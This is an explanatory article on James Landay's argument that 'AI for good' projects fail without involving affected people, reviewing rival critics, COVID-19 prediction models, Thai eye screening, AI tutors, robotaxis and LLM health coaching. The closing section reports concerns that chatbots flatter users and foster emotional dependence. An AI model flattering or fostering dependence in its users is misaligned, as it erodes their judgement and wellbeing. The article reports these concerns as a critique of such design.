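# James Landay's argument that "AI for good" isn't good enough

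## What did Landay argue, and where did he say it?

"AI for good", which some organisations call "AI for social good", is the common name for projects that apply artificial intelligence to social problems such as health, poverty or education. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argues that these projects often fail, or solve the wrong problem, because their builders do not involve the people the result will affect. He has made this case mainly in a lecture he has given since January 2023. In the abstract of *AI For Good Isn't Good Enough* (2023), Landay acknowledges that people in the field recognise what AI might do to humans and societies, but says that "simply recognizing these impacts is not enough." He says builders must design for a system's users, the community around them and society at large, and must involve designers, social scientists, experts such as doctors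 or lawyers, and members of the community early on.

On his slides for the January 2023 lecture, Landay writes that the AI fails "often" and that human-centered AI, his name for the alternative, offers a "better chance" of a good result. He gives no figure for either. Because his claim is about likelihood, testing it would require comparing many projects. One project that did well without consulting anybody would not refute it, nor would a single failure prove it.

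By 2019 companies, universities and governments had taken up the "AI for good" label. Moore's *AI for Not Bad* (2019) listed pages on "AI for social good" at Google, Facebook, IBM and Intel, an "AI for good" page at Microsoft, programmes at half a dozen universities, and workshops at the main machine-learning conferences. Mark Latonero's *AI For Good Is Often Bad*, a WIRED opinion piece published that November, also mentioned a United Nations summit in Geneva, by then in its third year, and a McKinsey report that analysed 160 cases. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, later counted 214 initiatives, according to the AI Now Institute, though that figure also includes work on AI ethics and governance.

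### Landay and Stanford HAI

Landay works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996. According to Stanford HAI's biography, his dissertation was the first to demonstrate sketching in a tool for designing user interfaces. The tool, SILK, let designers draw a screen by hand on a tablet and then operate the buttons and scroll bars they had drawn. After some years at Berkeley, he was a professor at the University of Washington from 2003 to 2013. His group there built UbiFit, a pager-sized exercise tracker that made a virtual garden bloom on the wearer's phone. He also directed an Intel research laboratory in Seattle from 2003 to 2006.

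Stanford HAI's *James Landay* (2024) recounts that before he joined Stanford in 2014, Landay spent a sabbatical choosing what to work on next, and settled on health, education and the environment. Those are standard "AI for good" subjects, so he had picked his own topics in much the same way before he criticized the approach.

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, or Stanford HAI, opened formally on March 18, 2019. Its first directors were Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost of the university. In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019) they trace the idea to a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016, when Li complained that the people building the technology nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering. In 2017 Li brought in Landay and the linguist and computer scientist Christopher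 Manning to develop the plan. The founders adopted three principles:

- Researchers should study and forecast AI's impact on people, and guide its development accordingly.
- AI applications should augment human capabilities and not replace humans.
- AI should become as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence.

All three turn up, reworded, in Landay's lecture. The next slide reads "Recognizing the impact is not enough", over a generated picture of a "tech bro" with a telescope while an asteroid strikes the Earth. Landay is therefore partly criticizing his own institute. He had insisted on the words "human-centered" in its name, and after the launch he noticed that colleagues meant different things by them. He let this pass at first, but later decided that the institute needed an agreed meaning. The 2024 profile gives two kinds of work that would fall outside it. An AI researcher who picks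 health as a topic without asking how the work will affect doctors, patients and society does not qualify. Neither does a sociologist who studies an algorithm's effects on workers only once it is in use, because timing matters to Landay as much as subject.

### From the 2019 essay to the lecture

Landay's argument is recorded in slides, abstracts, news reports and interviews, so much of it is available only as headings or as quotes selected by a reporter. No 2019 Medium essay in which he criticises "AI for good" has been found.

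Landay did publish an essay in 2019, *Smart Interfaces for Human-Centered AI*, but on a different theme. It appeared on Stanford HAI's website on March 12, a few days before the institute's launch. It opens with an office that senses its occupant's posture, tone of voice and breathing, infers a mood, and adjusts the light and sound to suit. Landay argues that AI depends on its interface as much as on its underlying capabilities. His precedent is Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration, which showed responsive text and a wooden mouse to people used to submitting code to a mainframe and waiting. He thinks present systems tend either to leave every decision to the user or to shut the user out. Amazon's Alexa can order a rug when given a clear instruction, but a user cannot point to a rug across the room and ask what another like it would cost. Landay wants new metaphors to replace the desktop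 and the window, design patterns for combining speech, gesture and touch, and guidelines with ways to test the result.

The essay contains nothing about "AI for good" and mentions almost no one except the person using the system. Within days, Ali Alkhatib, then a doctoral student in Landay's research group, objected in *anthropological intelligence* (2019) that an employer could use an office like the one the essay describes against the people who work in it.

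Landay used the sensing building again four years later, as the long worked example in the lecture, but he treated it differently. The January 2023 slides list protections for the occupants' privacy, followed by the comment "this is only user-centered". They then cover delivery people, visitors, food vendors outside the door, and who gets to enter such expensive buildings at all.

Landay's criticism of well-meant AI first appears on November 15, 2022, when he opened a Stanford HAI conference that he had organised with the bioengineer Russ Altman and the institute's Vanessa Parli. The conference's title, *AI in the Loop: Humans in Charge*, reversed the usual phrase "human in the loop", in which a person checks or confirms what a machine decides. The Stanford Daily reported him as saying that "recognizing the negative impacts of AI is not enough", with the failed diagnostic models of the COVID-19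 pandemic as his example. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) reports his further claim that nobody yet knows how to design AI so that it has a good effect on people. About two weeks later, he spoke to reporters about algorithms that advise judges on sentences. In remarks quoted in Axios' *The smartest AI is dumb without people* (2022), he said that the team building the system, rather than the neural network, was being asked to understand racism, and that computer scientists generally lack the training to do so.

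Landay first gave the lecture under its present title on January 24, 2023, at an online event hosted by the Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna. He gave it at University College London that April with the same abstract, and later that year at a workshop on AI and HCI at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In February 2024 he gave it at Stanford for BayCHI, the San Francisco Bay Area's society of HCI practitioners. In 2025 he spoke in Abu Dhabi, and that June he announced on Bluesky that he would speak again at a technology conference in Amsterdam. His Stanford design course included versions of the lecture in December 2023, December 2024 and November 2025.

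The core of the talk barely changed in that time. The argument follows the same steps, down to the wording of the headings. The 2025 slides introduce AI agents (systems that pursue goals and use tools on their own) and add gaming addiction and damage to reputations to the list of harms. Over those two and a half years, Landay sharpened his call for a design method more than the method itself. In November 2022 he admitted to his audience that "we're in the early days of finding the right design processes". In Abu Dhabi he still called the days "really early", according to MBZUAI's *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025).

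### What other critics published in 2019

Three other writers had attacked "AI for good" between September and December 2019, and they alleged worse things than Landay does.

Latonero, who writes on technology and human rights, opens the WIRED piece (reprinted by the Boston Global Forum) with a walk through a trade-show exhibit, an imitation savannah set up for TrailGuard AI, Intel's system against wildlife poaching. At the far end, a screen showed Latonero's own face in a frame, labeled "poacher" in red. Latonero then argues, in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that good intentions can hide both the root causes of a problem and the risks of experimenting on vulnerable people without safeguards. Latonero also objects to engineers who deploy tools for "global problems they know little about", a concern close to Landay's. But Landay worries chiefly that the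 tool won't work or won't address the real problem, whereas TrailGuard, if used on real people, could have worked well enough to get someone arrested.

Moore's *AI for Not Bad*, a journal article published in September 2019, criticizes the label itself. Moore had spent the previous year applying AI at a non-profit institute in Mumbai. He observes that a project usually counts as "for social good" because of its subject, such as health, poverty or climate, and calls this the domain definition. This definition includes projects that do harm. It also ignores problems that AI can bring to any domain: the energy used in training, low pay for the workers who label data, and the reuse of data for purposes other than the original one. As an example of such reuse, Moore describes data collected to improve how resources were distributed to parolees, which was later used in a model of how likely offenders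 were to commit new crimes.

Moore proposes a test to replace the domain definition. A good project should empower people, address the structural conditions that oppress them, and do at least as well as other uses of the same resources. A phone app that screens babies for birth defects might pass if its builders designed it with a West African community that has few doctors, and if training more medical staff for the same money would have achieved less. Moore argues that builders who won't commit to any such account of what makes a project good should call their work "AI for not bad".

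Landay's remark about researchers who simply pick health is the same objection Moore made five years earlier to defining AI for good by domain. Landay would change how a team works, while Moore wants the team to state what it means by good and then show a net benefit. Moore's list of institutions that take advantage of the vague language includes Stanford HAI.

Moore also wrote a November 2019 opinion piece in VentureBeat, though its closing complaint that self-congratulation "is not good enough" might make a reader think of Landay. It is the more political of Moore's two pieces. Moore writes that poverty and reoffending often result from institutional failure, and that technology that doesn't address their root causes diverts attention. The main example is a centre at the University of Southern California that promised to tackle society's hardest problems with AI, and whose projects included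 predicting whether crimes in Los Angeles were gang-related. In Moore's view, choosing that project was a political decision, and the words "social good" hid this. Moore does not reject the whole field, and expresses confidence in a Mumbai project that helps small farmers identify crop pests and had won an award from Google.

The criticism of the gang project came from Ben Green, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard, whose paper has a title very close to Landay's. Green presented *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019) that December at a workshop on AI for social good, to the people it criticises. He argues that their work lacks an account of what "good" means and of how an algorithm leads to social change. Without an account of social change, he says, computer scientists behave like a "greedy algorithm", which takes whichever next step looks best and never considers where the steps lead. Small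 technical improvements to policing could therefore entrench a system that someone taking a longer view would replace. A Chinese reading report on Green's paper gives the example of two kinds of work that both pass as social good: one makes the police more accountable and promotes alternatives to prison, and the other predicts and classifies crimes to help police investigations. Their aims conflict, and designing either one better would not settle which to pursue.

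That is a harder problem than any Landay poses, because the people affected by policing also disagree about it, and involving them all from the first meeting does not end the disagreement. He sometimes comes close to it. In the lecture he asks whether a city considering self-driving cars should build better public transit instead, and the 2023 and 2024 slides end with a quotation from the historian Ibram X. Kendi on the need for "an analysis of power", which is missing from the 2025 version. It is unknown whether Landay had read the 2019 critics. A slide of related work in the earlier versions lists Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* and two works on design method, but none of the three.

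## Why does he say "AI for good" projects go wrong?

Landay's reasoning takes up only a few slides of the lecture, and it runs in four steps:

1. Recognising that AI affects people is not enough.
2. Experts apply AI in an important area, and often the AI fails.
3. Often, too, they solve the wrong problem.
4. A team that studies and involves the affected people from the start has a better chance of a good result.

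The last step follows only if the projects went wrong because their builders neglected people. Landay makes that claim in interviews. In McKinsey's *The case for human-centered AI*, he says that people who approach AI for healthcare or education in a "technology-centered way" are less likely to achieve the good they intended. According to the summary of a podcast interview with him, the mistake is to start on a solution before understanding the problem, as engineers have typically done. Designers first observe and interview people until the problem is clear.

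Landay also says companies find their mistakes late because their safety groups check products shortly before release. At that point, he tells McKinsey, there is "a lot of incentive to just push something out the door", and the groups lack the standing to stop it. His example is computer vision systems that could not recognise Black women. He says the fault was fairly easy to fix, but the companies found it only after release, when critics publicly shamed them.

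### Failure, the wrong problem and harm

Three complaints about a well-meant project are easy to confuse: that it failed, that it answered the wrong question, and that it hurt people. Each needs different evidence. An accuracy test can reveal that a diagnostic tool misses the disease. To show that a working tool solves the wrong problem, a critic has to argue that another problem mattered more. Even an accurate tool can cause harm, which can be found only by looking at what happens to people afterwards.

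Landay says plainly that "AI for good" projects fail and that they solve the wrong problem, but he is more guarded about whether they cause harm. The lecture opens with manipulated social networks and biased sentencing, which he presents as effects of AI in general. The Stanford Daily paraphrased his 2022 conference remarks as saying that failures in AI can lead to "negative social impacts or unsolved problems". He comes closest to claiming harm in Stanford HAI's 2024 profile, where he says that designing for users, communities and society together would make systems less likely to have "a negative impact on society". He does not say that well-meant projects usually hurt people, a claim closer to what some of the 2019 critics alleged.

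Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies automation in hotels and casinos with the union Unite Here, also spoke at the 2022 conference. Stanford HAI reported that she described a casino that had replaced its bartenders with automated systems. The systems made the drinks, but they made the cocktail servers' work worse. The servers complained that the machine was slow and the drinks were poor. They had to send in smaller orders to avoid contamination, and they earned fewer tips. This is one anecdote, and the casino's system wasn't an "AI for good" project, but the servers could have predicted much of this if anyone had asked them.

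### The COVID-19 models

Landay's main example is the failed COVID-19 models he mentioned at the 2022 conference. He said AI experts had built them, and he cited a review led by Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University. Her team assessed 232 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting patients' risk, and found none fit for clinical use and two worth developing.

Those figures match the version of the review he was citing. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) published *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* in the BMJ as a "living" review, which they updated as new models appeared. For the version with 232 models, accepted in January 2021, they screened 37,421 titles and included 169 studies. At least two reviewers independently extracted the details of each model and rated its risk of bias with PROBAST, a standard tool that covers the choice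 of patients, the measurements that go into the model, the definition of the outcome and the statistical analysis. A high risk of bias means the model will probably do worse on new patients than its builders reported. The reviewers rated 226 models at high risk and could not determine the risk for the other six.

So "none fit for clinical use" is a judgement about the quality of the studies. The reviewers did not test the models in hospitals.

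Most of the problems were in the statistics, where 218 of the 232 models were at high risk. The median model was trained on 338 patients, of whom 69 had the outcome it was meant to predict. With so few cases, a model easily overfits, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the sample. The builders of 50 models had not validated them at all, even on their own data. Some teams left out patients still in hospital when the study ended, and so trained only on those who had died or recovered.

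The two promising models used far more data. Jehi and colleagues developed their diagnostic model on 11,672 patients, and the 4C Mortality Score, which predicts death in hospital, drew on 35,463. They scored 0.84 and 0.77 on the C index, which measures how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of the rejected models had reported scores above 0.99.

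MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) explains how a bad model can look that good. Derek Driggs, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, and his colleagues had reviewed 415 tools that used medical images and reached the same verdict as Wynants. Many developers had unknowingly used children's chest scans as their examples of patients without COVID-19, so their models learned to recognise children. Driggs's group trained a model on scans of patients who were standing or lying down. Sicker patients were more often lying down, so the model learned to predict risk from position. Other models learned to recognise the fonts that particular hospitals used to label their scans.

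The BMJ had accepted the final version of the review in July 2022, before Landay spoke that November. In this version, Wynants and colleagues left out the diagnostic models, because tests for the virus had become widely available, and rated only models that predict who will catch the disease or how it will progress. They counted each outside test of an existing model as a separate entry.

| | Version Landay cited | Final version |
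|---|---|---|
| Literature searched up to | 1 July 2020 | 17 February 2021 |
| Entries rated | 232 | 606 |
| Low risk of bias | 0 | 29 |
| Unclear risk | 6 | 32 |
| High risk | 226 | 545 |
| Models singled out as promising | 2 | 8 |

The eight include four Qcovid models, which predict hospital admission and death in the British population, and a score for sorting patients in emergency departments. Landay's "none" was therefore out of date for prognostic models, although the reviewers still wanted further testing of all eight. His general picture holds up well, since only seven of the 381 newly developed models in the final version were at low risk of bias. There is no newer rating for the diagnostic models he also had in mind.

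His description of the builders needs a larger correction, because they were not all AI experts moving into medicine. According to MIT Technology Review, some were AI researchers who lacked the medical knowledge to spot flaws in the data, and others were medical researchers who lacked the mathematical skills to compensate for those flaws. The models in the review also ranged from simple scoring rules to deep learning, and the Jehi model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

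The reasons for rejection only partly support Landay's diagnosis. In the final version of the review, the most common faults were too few patients (408 of the 606 entries), incomplete or inappropriate evaluation (338) and poor handling of missing data (290). In a quarter of the entries, the only serious faults were in the analysis, and a good statistician would have helped those teams more than meeting with patients. PROBAST also has no heading for who was on the team or whom they consulted, so we can't tell from the review whether teams that involved clinicians did any better.

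Still, some of the faults look like what Landay describes. In the version he cited, the care setting was unclear for 75 of the 232 models. In the final version, 387 of the 593 entries for patients already diagnosed did not specify what period the prediction covered. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know whether "low risk" means tonight or this month. A team that began with the doctor's decision instead of the available data would be unlikely to leave that out.

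Driggs told MIT Technology Review that working more with clinicians and sharing models openly would solve "maybe 50%" of the issues. That is a rough guess about both remedies together, and Landay proposes only the first. It fits his demand for doctors on the team, since a radiologist would probably have noticed the children in the data, but it has no bearing on his claim that builders should also involve patients and the wider community. Wynants also blames duplicated work, which a better design process would not fix. Hundreds of groups built nearly identical models when they could have tested existing ones, and academic careers offer little reward for testing someone else's model.

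### Radiologists

Landay illustrates the wrong problem by quoting Curt Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and AI researcher. Langlotz says "Will AI replace radiologists?" is the wrong question, and the right answer is "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." Landay added the line "Human + Agent Collaboration" underneath in the 2025 slides.

Langlotz's line is good, but it is a weak example of a project going wrong. He is predicting what will happen to a profession, and the slide doesn't include a project that wasted effort trying to replace radiologists. Landay presumably means that someone trying to build a machine that reads scans on its own will build something different and less useful than someone trying to help the person reading them.

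The best recent evidence on that point is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the mammograms without AI, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

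This is a success for AI that assists a specialist, which is the side of Langlotz's question that Landay favours. But the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show that replacement was the wrong goal. Assistance and replacement are also harder to separate than the slide suggests. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial. A hospital could respond by screening more women or by employing fewer radiologists, and Langlotz's remark doesn't help it choose between them.

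Langlotz also leads a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, which developed models to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans. Stanford University's *Initiative* page on human-centered AI calls these models "critical in managing the pandemic" and includes Langlotz's line about radiologists, but Landay, who is also at Stanford, was using the same kind of work as an example of failure. The BMJ review rated all 75 of the image-based diagnostic models it covered at high or unclear risk of bias, although Stanford's may not have been among them.

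### Eye screening in Thailand

A case that is not on Landay's slides supports his premise more directly. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes for it each year, but Fudzilla reported that the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist. Google had a deep-learning system that could read the photographs on the spot.

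*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had compared such a system with human graders on 25,326 images from the Thai national screening programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess.

Clinics cannot choose their images that way. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the system at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses. They found that local conditions affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. A test on stored, gradable images could not have shown any of this. Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google Health, drew much the same lesson as Landay, telling NZ Optics that it was important to "engage meaningfully with clinicians and patients before the technology is widely deployed."

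Yet the project did not collapse. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at identifying the sight-threatening form of the disease. Retina specialists read every image again as a precaution. The trial ended just before the field study appeared, so the results do not reflect fixes Google made after hearing from the nurses in that study.

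The Thai case supports Landay's argument better than the pandemic models do, because the researchers studied how conditions in the clinics affected the system and the people around it. It does not prove his point, since nobody compared this system with one that nurses had helped design from the beginning.

### How often do projects fail?

There is no known census of "AI for good" projects and their results that would quantify Landay's "often". The BMJ review is the closest to a count, but it covers one kind of tool in the first year of an emergency, and it rates methods rather than outcomes. A fair estimate would also have to include projects that succeeded without publicity and projects that their builders abandoned without publishing anything.

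In education, one of the fields Landay chose, three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. The stronger students gained most. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee and found similarly small gains from the Khan Academy learning platform with and without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

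Landay's argument is a plausible explanation for these results, but the trials did not test it. His supporters could point out that teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, and that students ignored a tutor nobody had asked them about. But the trials also differed in the pupils' ages, the software, the length of use and what the researchers measured, and any of these might explain why one group gained and another lost.

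## What does he propose instead?

Landay wants teams to study more people than those who will operate a system, and to start before anyone has decided what to build. On his slides, human-centered AI comes down to whom a team studies to find problems, develop solutions and evaluate systems. In the abstract of his February 2024 talk, Landay divides those people into three levels:

| Level | Whom the team considers | Techniques | When |
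|---|---|---|---|
| User | People who will operate the system | Designing for their needs and abilities, and testing versions with them | Repeatedly, as the design improves |
| Community | People it affects who don't operate it | Participatory techniques, in which they help define the problem and shape the solution | In the early stages |
| Society | A whole city, economy or country | Forecasting the effects and trying to steer them | Throughout the project |

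The user level is ordinary practice in HCI, and Landay thinks most companies stop there. According to MBZUAI, he said in Abu Dhabi in 2025 that the other two levels are needed because AI systems have "many more side effects than traditional computing systems".

Landay's instructions become less specific as he moves from the user level to the society level. Testing a screen with users is routine, and designers can choose from many participatory methods, but he names no forecasting technique for the society level. In the McKinsey interview, he instead suggests that designers of popular systems ask what harm a system might do if it succeeded and how they would reduce that harm. He says fixing a problem early costs much less than fixing it after release. He also expects work at the community level to change who counts as a user, because a team may find that some of the people around a system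 should be using it too.

Computer scientists have no training for much of this, so Landay's second requirement is a team that also includes social scientists, outside experts and community members. He said at the 2022 conference that the experts must be "true partners on a project from the start", according to Stanford HAI. This is also his remedy for the safety groups that can't stop a release. He argues that an ethicist who has been on the team since the first meeting will find problems sooner and have the standing to get them fixed.

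Stanford HAI applies part of this proposal to its internal research grants. Landay told McKinsey that the sole criterion for these grants is whether a project brings together people from different schools or departments. He admits that this causes confusion. An English professor, a colleague from the medical school and Landay himself turned out to mean different things by "pilot study". The criterion gets experts from different fields, such as law and engineering, to work together, but it doesn't bring in people such as patients or bus drivers.

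Little of this is new, and Landay's slides included one crediting earlier work until he dropped it from the 2025 version. *Value Sensitive Design*, by Batya Friedman and David Hendry, sets out a method for building human values into technology. Designers who follow it consider "indirect stakeholders", people who are affected by a system but never use it, which is close to Landay's community level. In *Design Justice*, Sasha Costanza-Chock goes further than Landay, arguing that the communities a design affects should lead the work. "Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction", by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, belongs mostly to the user level, with 18 recommendations for interfaces, such as making clear what a system can do and how well. Landay's contribution is to combine these levels in one process and to require a team that covers all of them.

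### Self-driving cars and criminal sentences

Landay usually explains the levels with a self-driving car. The user is the driver, whose needs and abilities determine what should appear on the console. The community consists of pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, who have to share the road with the car. At the society level, the team asks transport experts what such cars would do to a city or region. In 2022 Landay cited a Texas study whose researchers predicted more congestion, because people would move farther from work and commute in. If so, he asked, should we put the resources into public transport instead?

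Stanford HAI's account of the talk does not identify the study, but two candidates are close matches. SSTI's *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT* (2022), published seven months before the talk, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in Austin. The researchers found that people who like automated features tend to drive less than others, but that the features cancel this out and lead to more driving overall. They warned of longer commutes, sprawl and congestion, which is nearly what Landay said, but they studied cars that still need a driver.

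The other candidate, *On Investigating the Potential Effects of Private Autonomous Vehicle Use*, deals with fully self-driving cars. Moore, Lavieri and colleagues surveyed 1,607 commuters in Dallas-Fort Worth in 2017. (This Moore is a transport engineer, not the critic who wrote *AI for Not Bad*.) They asked people whether they would move farther from work if they owned a self-driving car, and how much longer they would be willing to commute. They estimated that people would value saving commuting time about 30% less than they do now, whereas many earlier simulations had assumed a drop of 50% or more. Even so, they calculated that the region could spread outwards by up to 68% if planners did nothing. That is a large figure to base on a hypothetical question, especially as the respondents were a convenience sample with an unusual liking for technology.

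More recently, Stephen Mattingly and Farah Naz of the University of Texas at Arlington combined the results of 26 earlier studies. On average, these predicted a 5.95% rise in the distance vehicles travel, according to Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*. The rise was 6.9% for unshared cars and 5.3% for shared ones, so sharing helps a little, but robotaxis would still add traffic. Mattingly told Vox that the increase would be "completely sufficient to break the road" by jamming key intersections, as Streetsblog USA (2026) reported.

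SMU's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion* reports more favourable results, from a study led by Khaled Abdelghany of Southern Methodist University in Dallas. His team ran 25 experiments, set in 2045, on the computer model that regional planners use. When every car was driverless, traffic delay fell by 33% because the cars drove more smoothly and braked less. The total time vehicles spent on the road still fell by at least 19% when the team moved households and jobs away from the centre. This doesn't directly answer Landay's worry about people moving away from their jobs, because in this scenario jobs moved out as well.

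Both findings could be right, since cars can cover more miles and still spend less time in jams. But the 33% depends on full adoption, and the benefit was smaller when some cars still had human drivers. A city might get the extra miles years before it gets the smoother flow. A team that followed Landay's advice and consulted transport experts early would get two answers, and he doesn't say how it should choose between them.

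The safety record is clearer. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. That is good for passengers and the people around them. But robotaxis have also obstructed emergency crews, as in San Francisco in 2023, and firefighters are part of the community level, just as cyclists are.

Waymo's designers also think in levels. In May 2025 its head of user experience, Ryan Powell, gave a talk on building trust in self-driving cars among individuals, communities and whole cities, which the Institute of Design (2025) released as a podcast. Trust is a narrower aim than Landay's, because a team that wants people to trust the car has already decided to build it. Landay's question about public transport comes before that decision, and it isn't really one for designers, because a car company can't decide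 to build a metro. A city can, and it can also follow Naz's recommendation not to price or regulate the cars in ways that draw riders off buses and trains. An interviewee in Streetsblog NYC (2026) doubts that robotaxis will feed passengers to public transport or reduce car ownership, because Uber and Lyft made the same promises and didn't keep them. None of this work compares what a city would achieve by spending the same money on transit instead, so Landay's question is still open.

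In another of Landay's examples, an algorithm recommends criminal sentences, and its user is the judge. Axios, reporting on the event where Landay discussed the case, added that the algorithm must also serve victims, perpetrators and society as a whole, and that many Americans would want it to weigh the effect of imprisoning a significant portion of African American men. Sentencing is a harder problem than self-driving cars because a victim and a defendant, who are both at the community level, may want opposite things, while cyclists and pedestrians want much the same thing.

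### Buildings that sense people

Landay also applies the method to his own research on buildings that respond to the people inside them. The idea resembles the sensing office in his 2019 essay, but he and his colleagues began by asking which features of a building affect people.

Douglas and colleagues published that experiment in the journal Building and Environment in 2022. In a controlled laboratory study with 412 participants, they compared natural with artificial materials, natural with artificial light, and "diverse" with "non-diverse" representations, presumably of people. Each of the eight combinations had between 42 and 60 participants. The researchers asked participants how stressed they felt and put them through a stressful task while measuring the electrical activity of their skin, which rises with stress.

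According to Landay's slides, natural materials and windows reduced stress. He shows skin measurements only for materials. Participants surrounded by natural materials had a weaker physical reaction to the stressful task. The evidence for windows may therefore rest on self-reports. The slides don't give the size of either effect or any result for the representations, so an architect couldn't use them to estimate how much a wooden wall would reduce stress.

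That experiment didn't use AI. In the next stage, the researchers want to use AI to estimate stress, creativity, productivity and so on by combining data from the building, personal devices and people's own reports. The building could then adapt. Because this requires a lot of monitoring, they made every study opt-in, attended to security and consulted stakeholders about privacy. Landay calls these precautions "only user-centered". An employee can read a consent form and decline, but a courier crossing the lobby probably never sees one.

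His slides list people whom such precautions miss, including couriers, visitors, food vendors outside and anyone who can't get into such expensive buildings. They also list people with invisible disabilities or marginalised identities that they don't wish to disclose. These people have the most to fear from the sensors, because a system that infers stress from someone's body might reveal a condition they have kept from their employer. Landay also groups "building residents" and "management" together as users, although their interests can clash, as Alkhatib had pointed out about the 2019 office.

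Landay's group developed a design workshop to bring in more people. Haghighi, Jörke and colleagues presented it at the Designing Interactive Systems conference in 2023. The workshop teaches what they call implication design, which means shaping a product to show its ethical implications or protect people from them. One of their examples is Eyecam, a webcam shaped like a human eye that blinks and looks around to remind people it is there. Another is Alias, a device that blocks a smart speaker's microphones when the speaker isn't in use.

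The workshop has three rounds and requires no technical knowledge. Participants first speculate together about what a technology might lead to and turn the results into a deck of cards. They then practise implication design, and finally use the cards to play a role-playing game.

In his 2025 slides, Landay shows how three groups of older adults responded to a scenario in which they imagine a talking device that a doctor has programmed to ask about their health. The device passes what it learns to the doctor, gives advice and keeps them company. One participant wanted different levels of access for the doctor, a nurse, the building's security staff, family and friends. Another designed three buttons: blue to calm the user's breathing in a panic, red to "stop everything" and yellow to "resume life". A third proposed a detector in the doorway that would stop a caregiver from leaving with more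 money than they came with.

An engineer worrying about data security might never have considered what a caregiver could carry out in their pockets, so the workshop produced something that the opt-in studies had not. But the doorway detector also shows a risk of consulting one affected group at a time. It protects the older person by searching a low-paid worker at the end of every visit, and Landay's slides quote no caregivers. He does consider care workers later, when he proposes technology that would help older people stay at home while improving their health aides' skills. He presents the participants' ideas as sketches and reports no product built or changed because of them.

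### Chatbots and language models

The talking health device in Landay's lecture was similar to a chatbot, and he has since taken the method further in that direction. At Davos in January 2026, he told BCG (2026) that he was working on a personalised AI fitness coach. In the same interview, he described design for community and society as a process "that we can develop", so he did not regard it as finished.

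*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a long survey that Landay co-authored, discusses such a coach in detail. According to the survey, the usual approach would be to feed a person's exercise data to a language model and have it produce advice. Jörke and colleagues instead began by interviewing health experts and likely users. The experts described their job as staying "in the passenger seat" while clients worked out their own goals, and they avoided giving unsolicited advice. A standard chatbot does roughly the reverse. The team therefore built GPTCoach around motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Trained experts who later reviewed the transcripts judged what GPTCoach said to be consistent with the technique, or at least neutral, more than 93% of the time.

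The team then put the coach into a phone app called Bloom, as a cartoon bee named Beebo, and tested it for four weeks with 54 people, some of whom got a version without the language model. People with Beebo used the app five times as much. They also reported enjoying exercise more and being easier on themselves when they missed a goal, but they did not exercise more than the others.

Ziems and colleagues credit the changes in attitude to the design process rather than to a more capable model. The interviews clearly changed what the team built, which is the best support for Landay's method in any of his own examples. But the trial compared Beebo with no chatbot. Measuring the interviews' effect would require comparing Beebo with a coaching chatbot designed without them. The team also consulted only experts and prospective users, so the project barely addresses the upper two levels.

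*Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a shorter report for companies, followed in July 2026, again with Landay as a co-author. It replaces the three levels with a map of the people a model affects. The map includes groups with no counterpart in the self-driving car example, such as the workers who label training data and the communities whose writing ends up in it. It also covers people who never use the model themselves, like a patient whose doctor consults one.

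Zhao and colleagues ask companies to look for harm that builds up slowly, which ordinary safety tests tend to miss. A chatbot that flatters its users may weaken their critical thinking, and one that acts as a companion may make them emotionally dependent. People who rely on a model at work can lose skills. To detect these effects, the authors recommend field experiments and studies that follow users over time, in addition to benchmarks. These recommendations are more specific than anything Landay's lecture offers for the society level, although most of the harms they address affect individual users.

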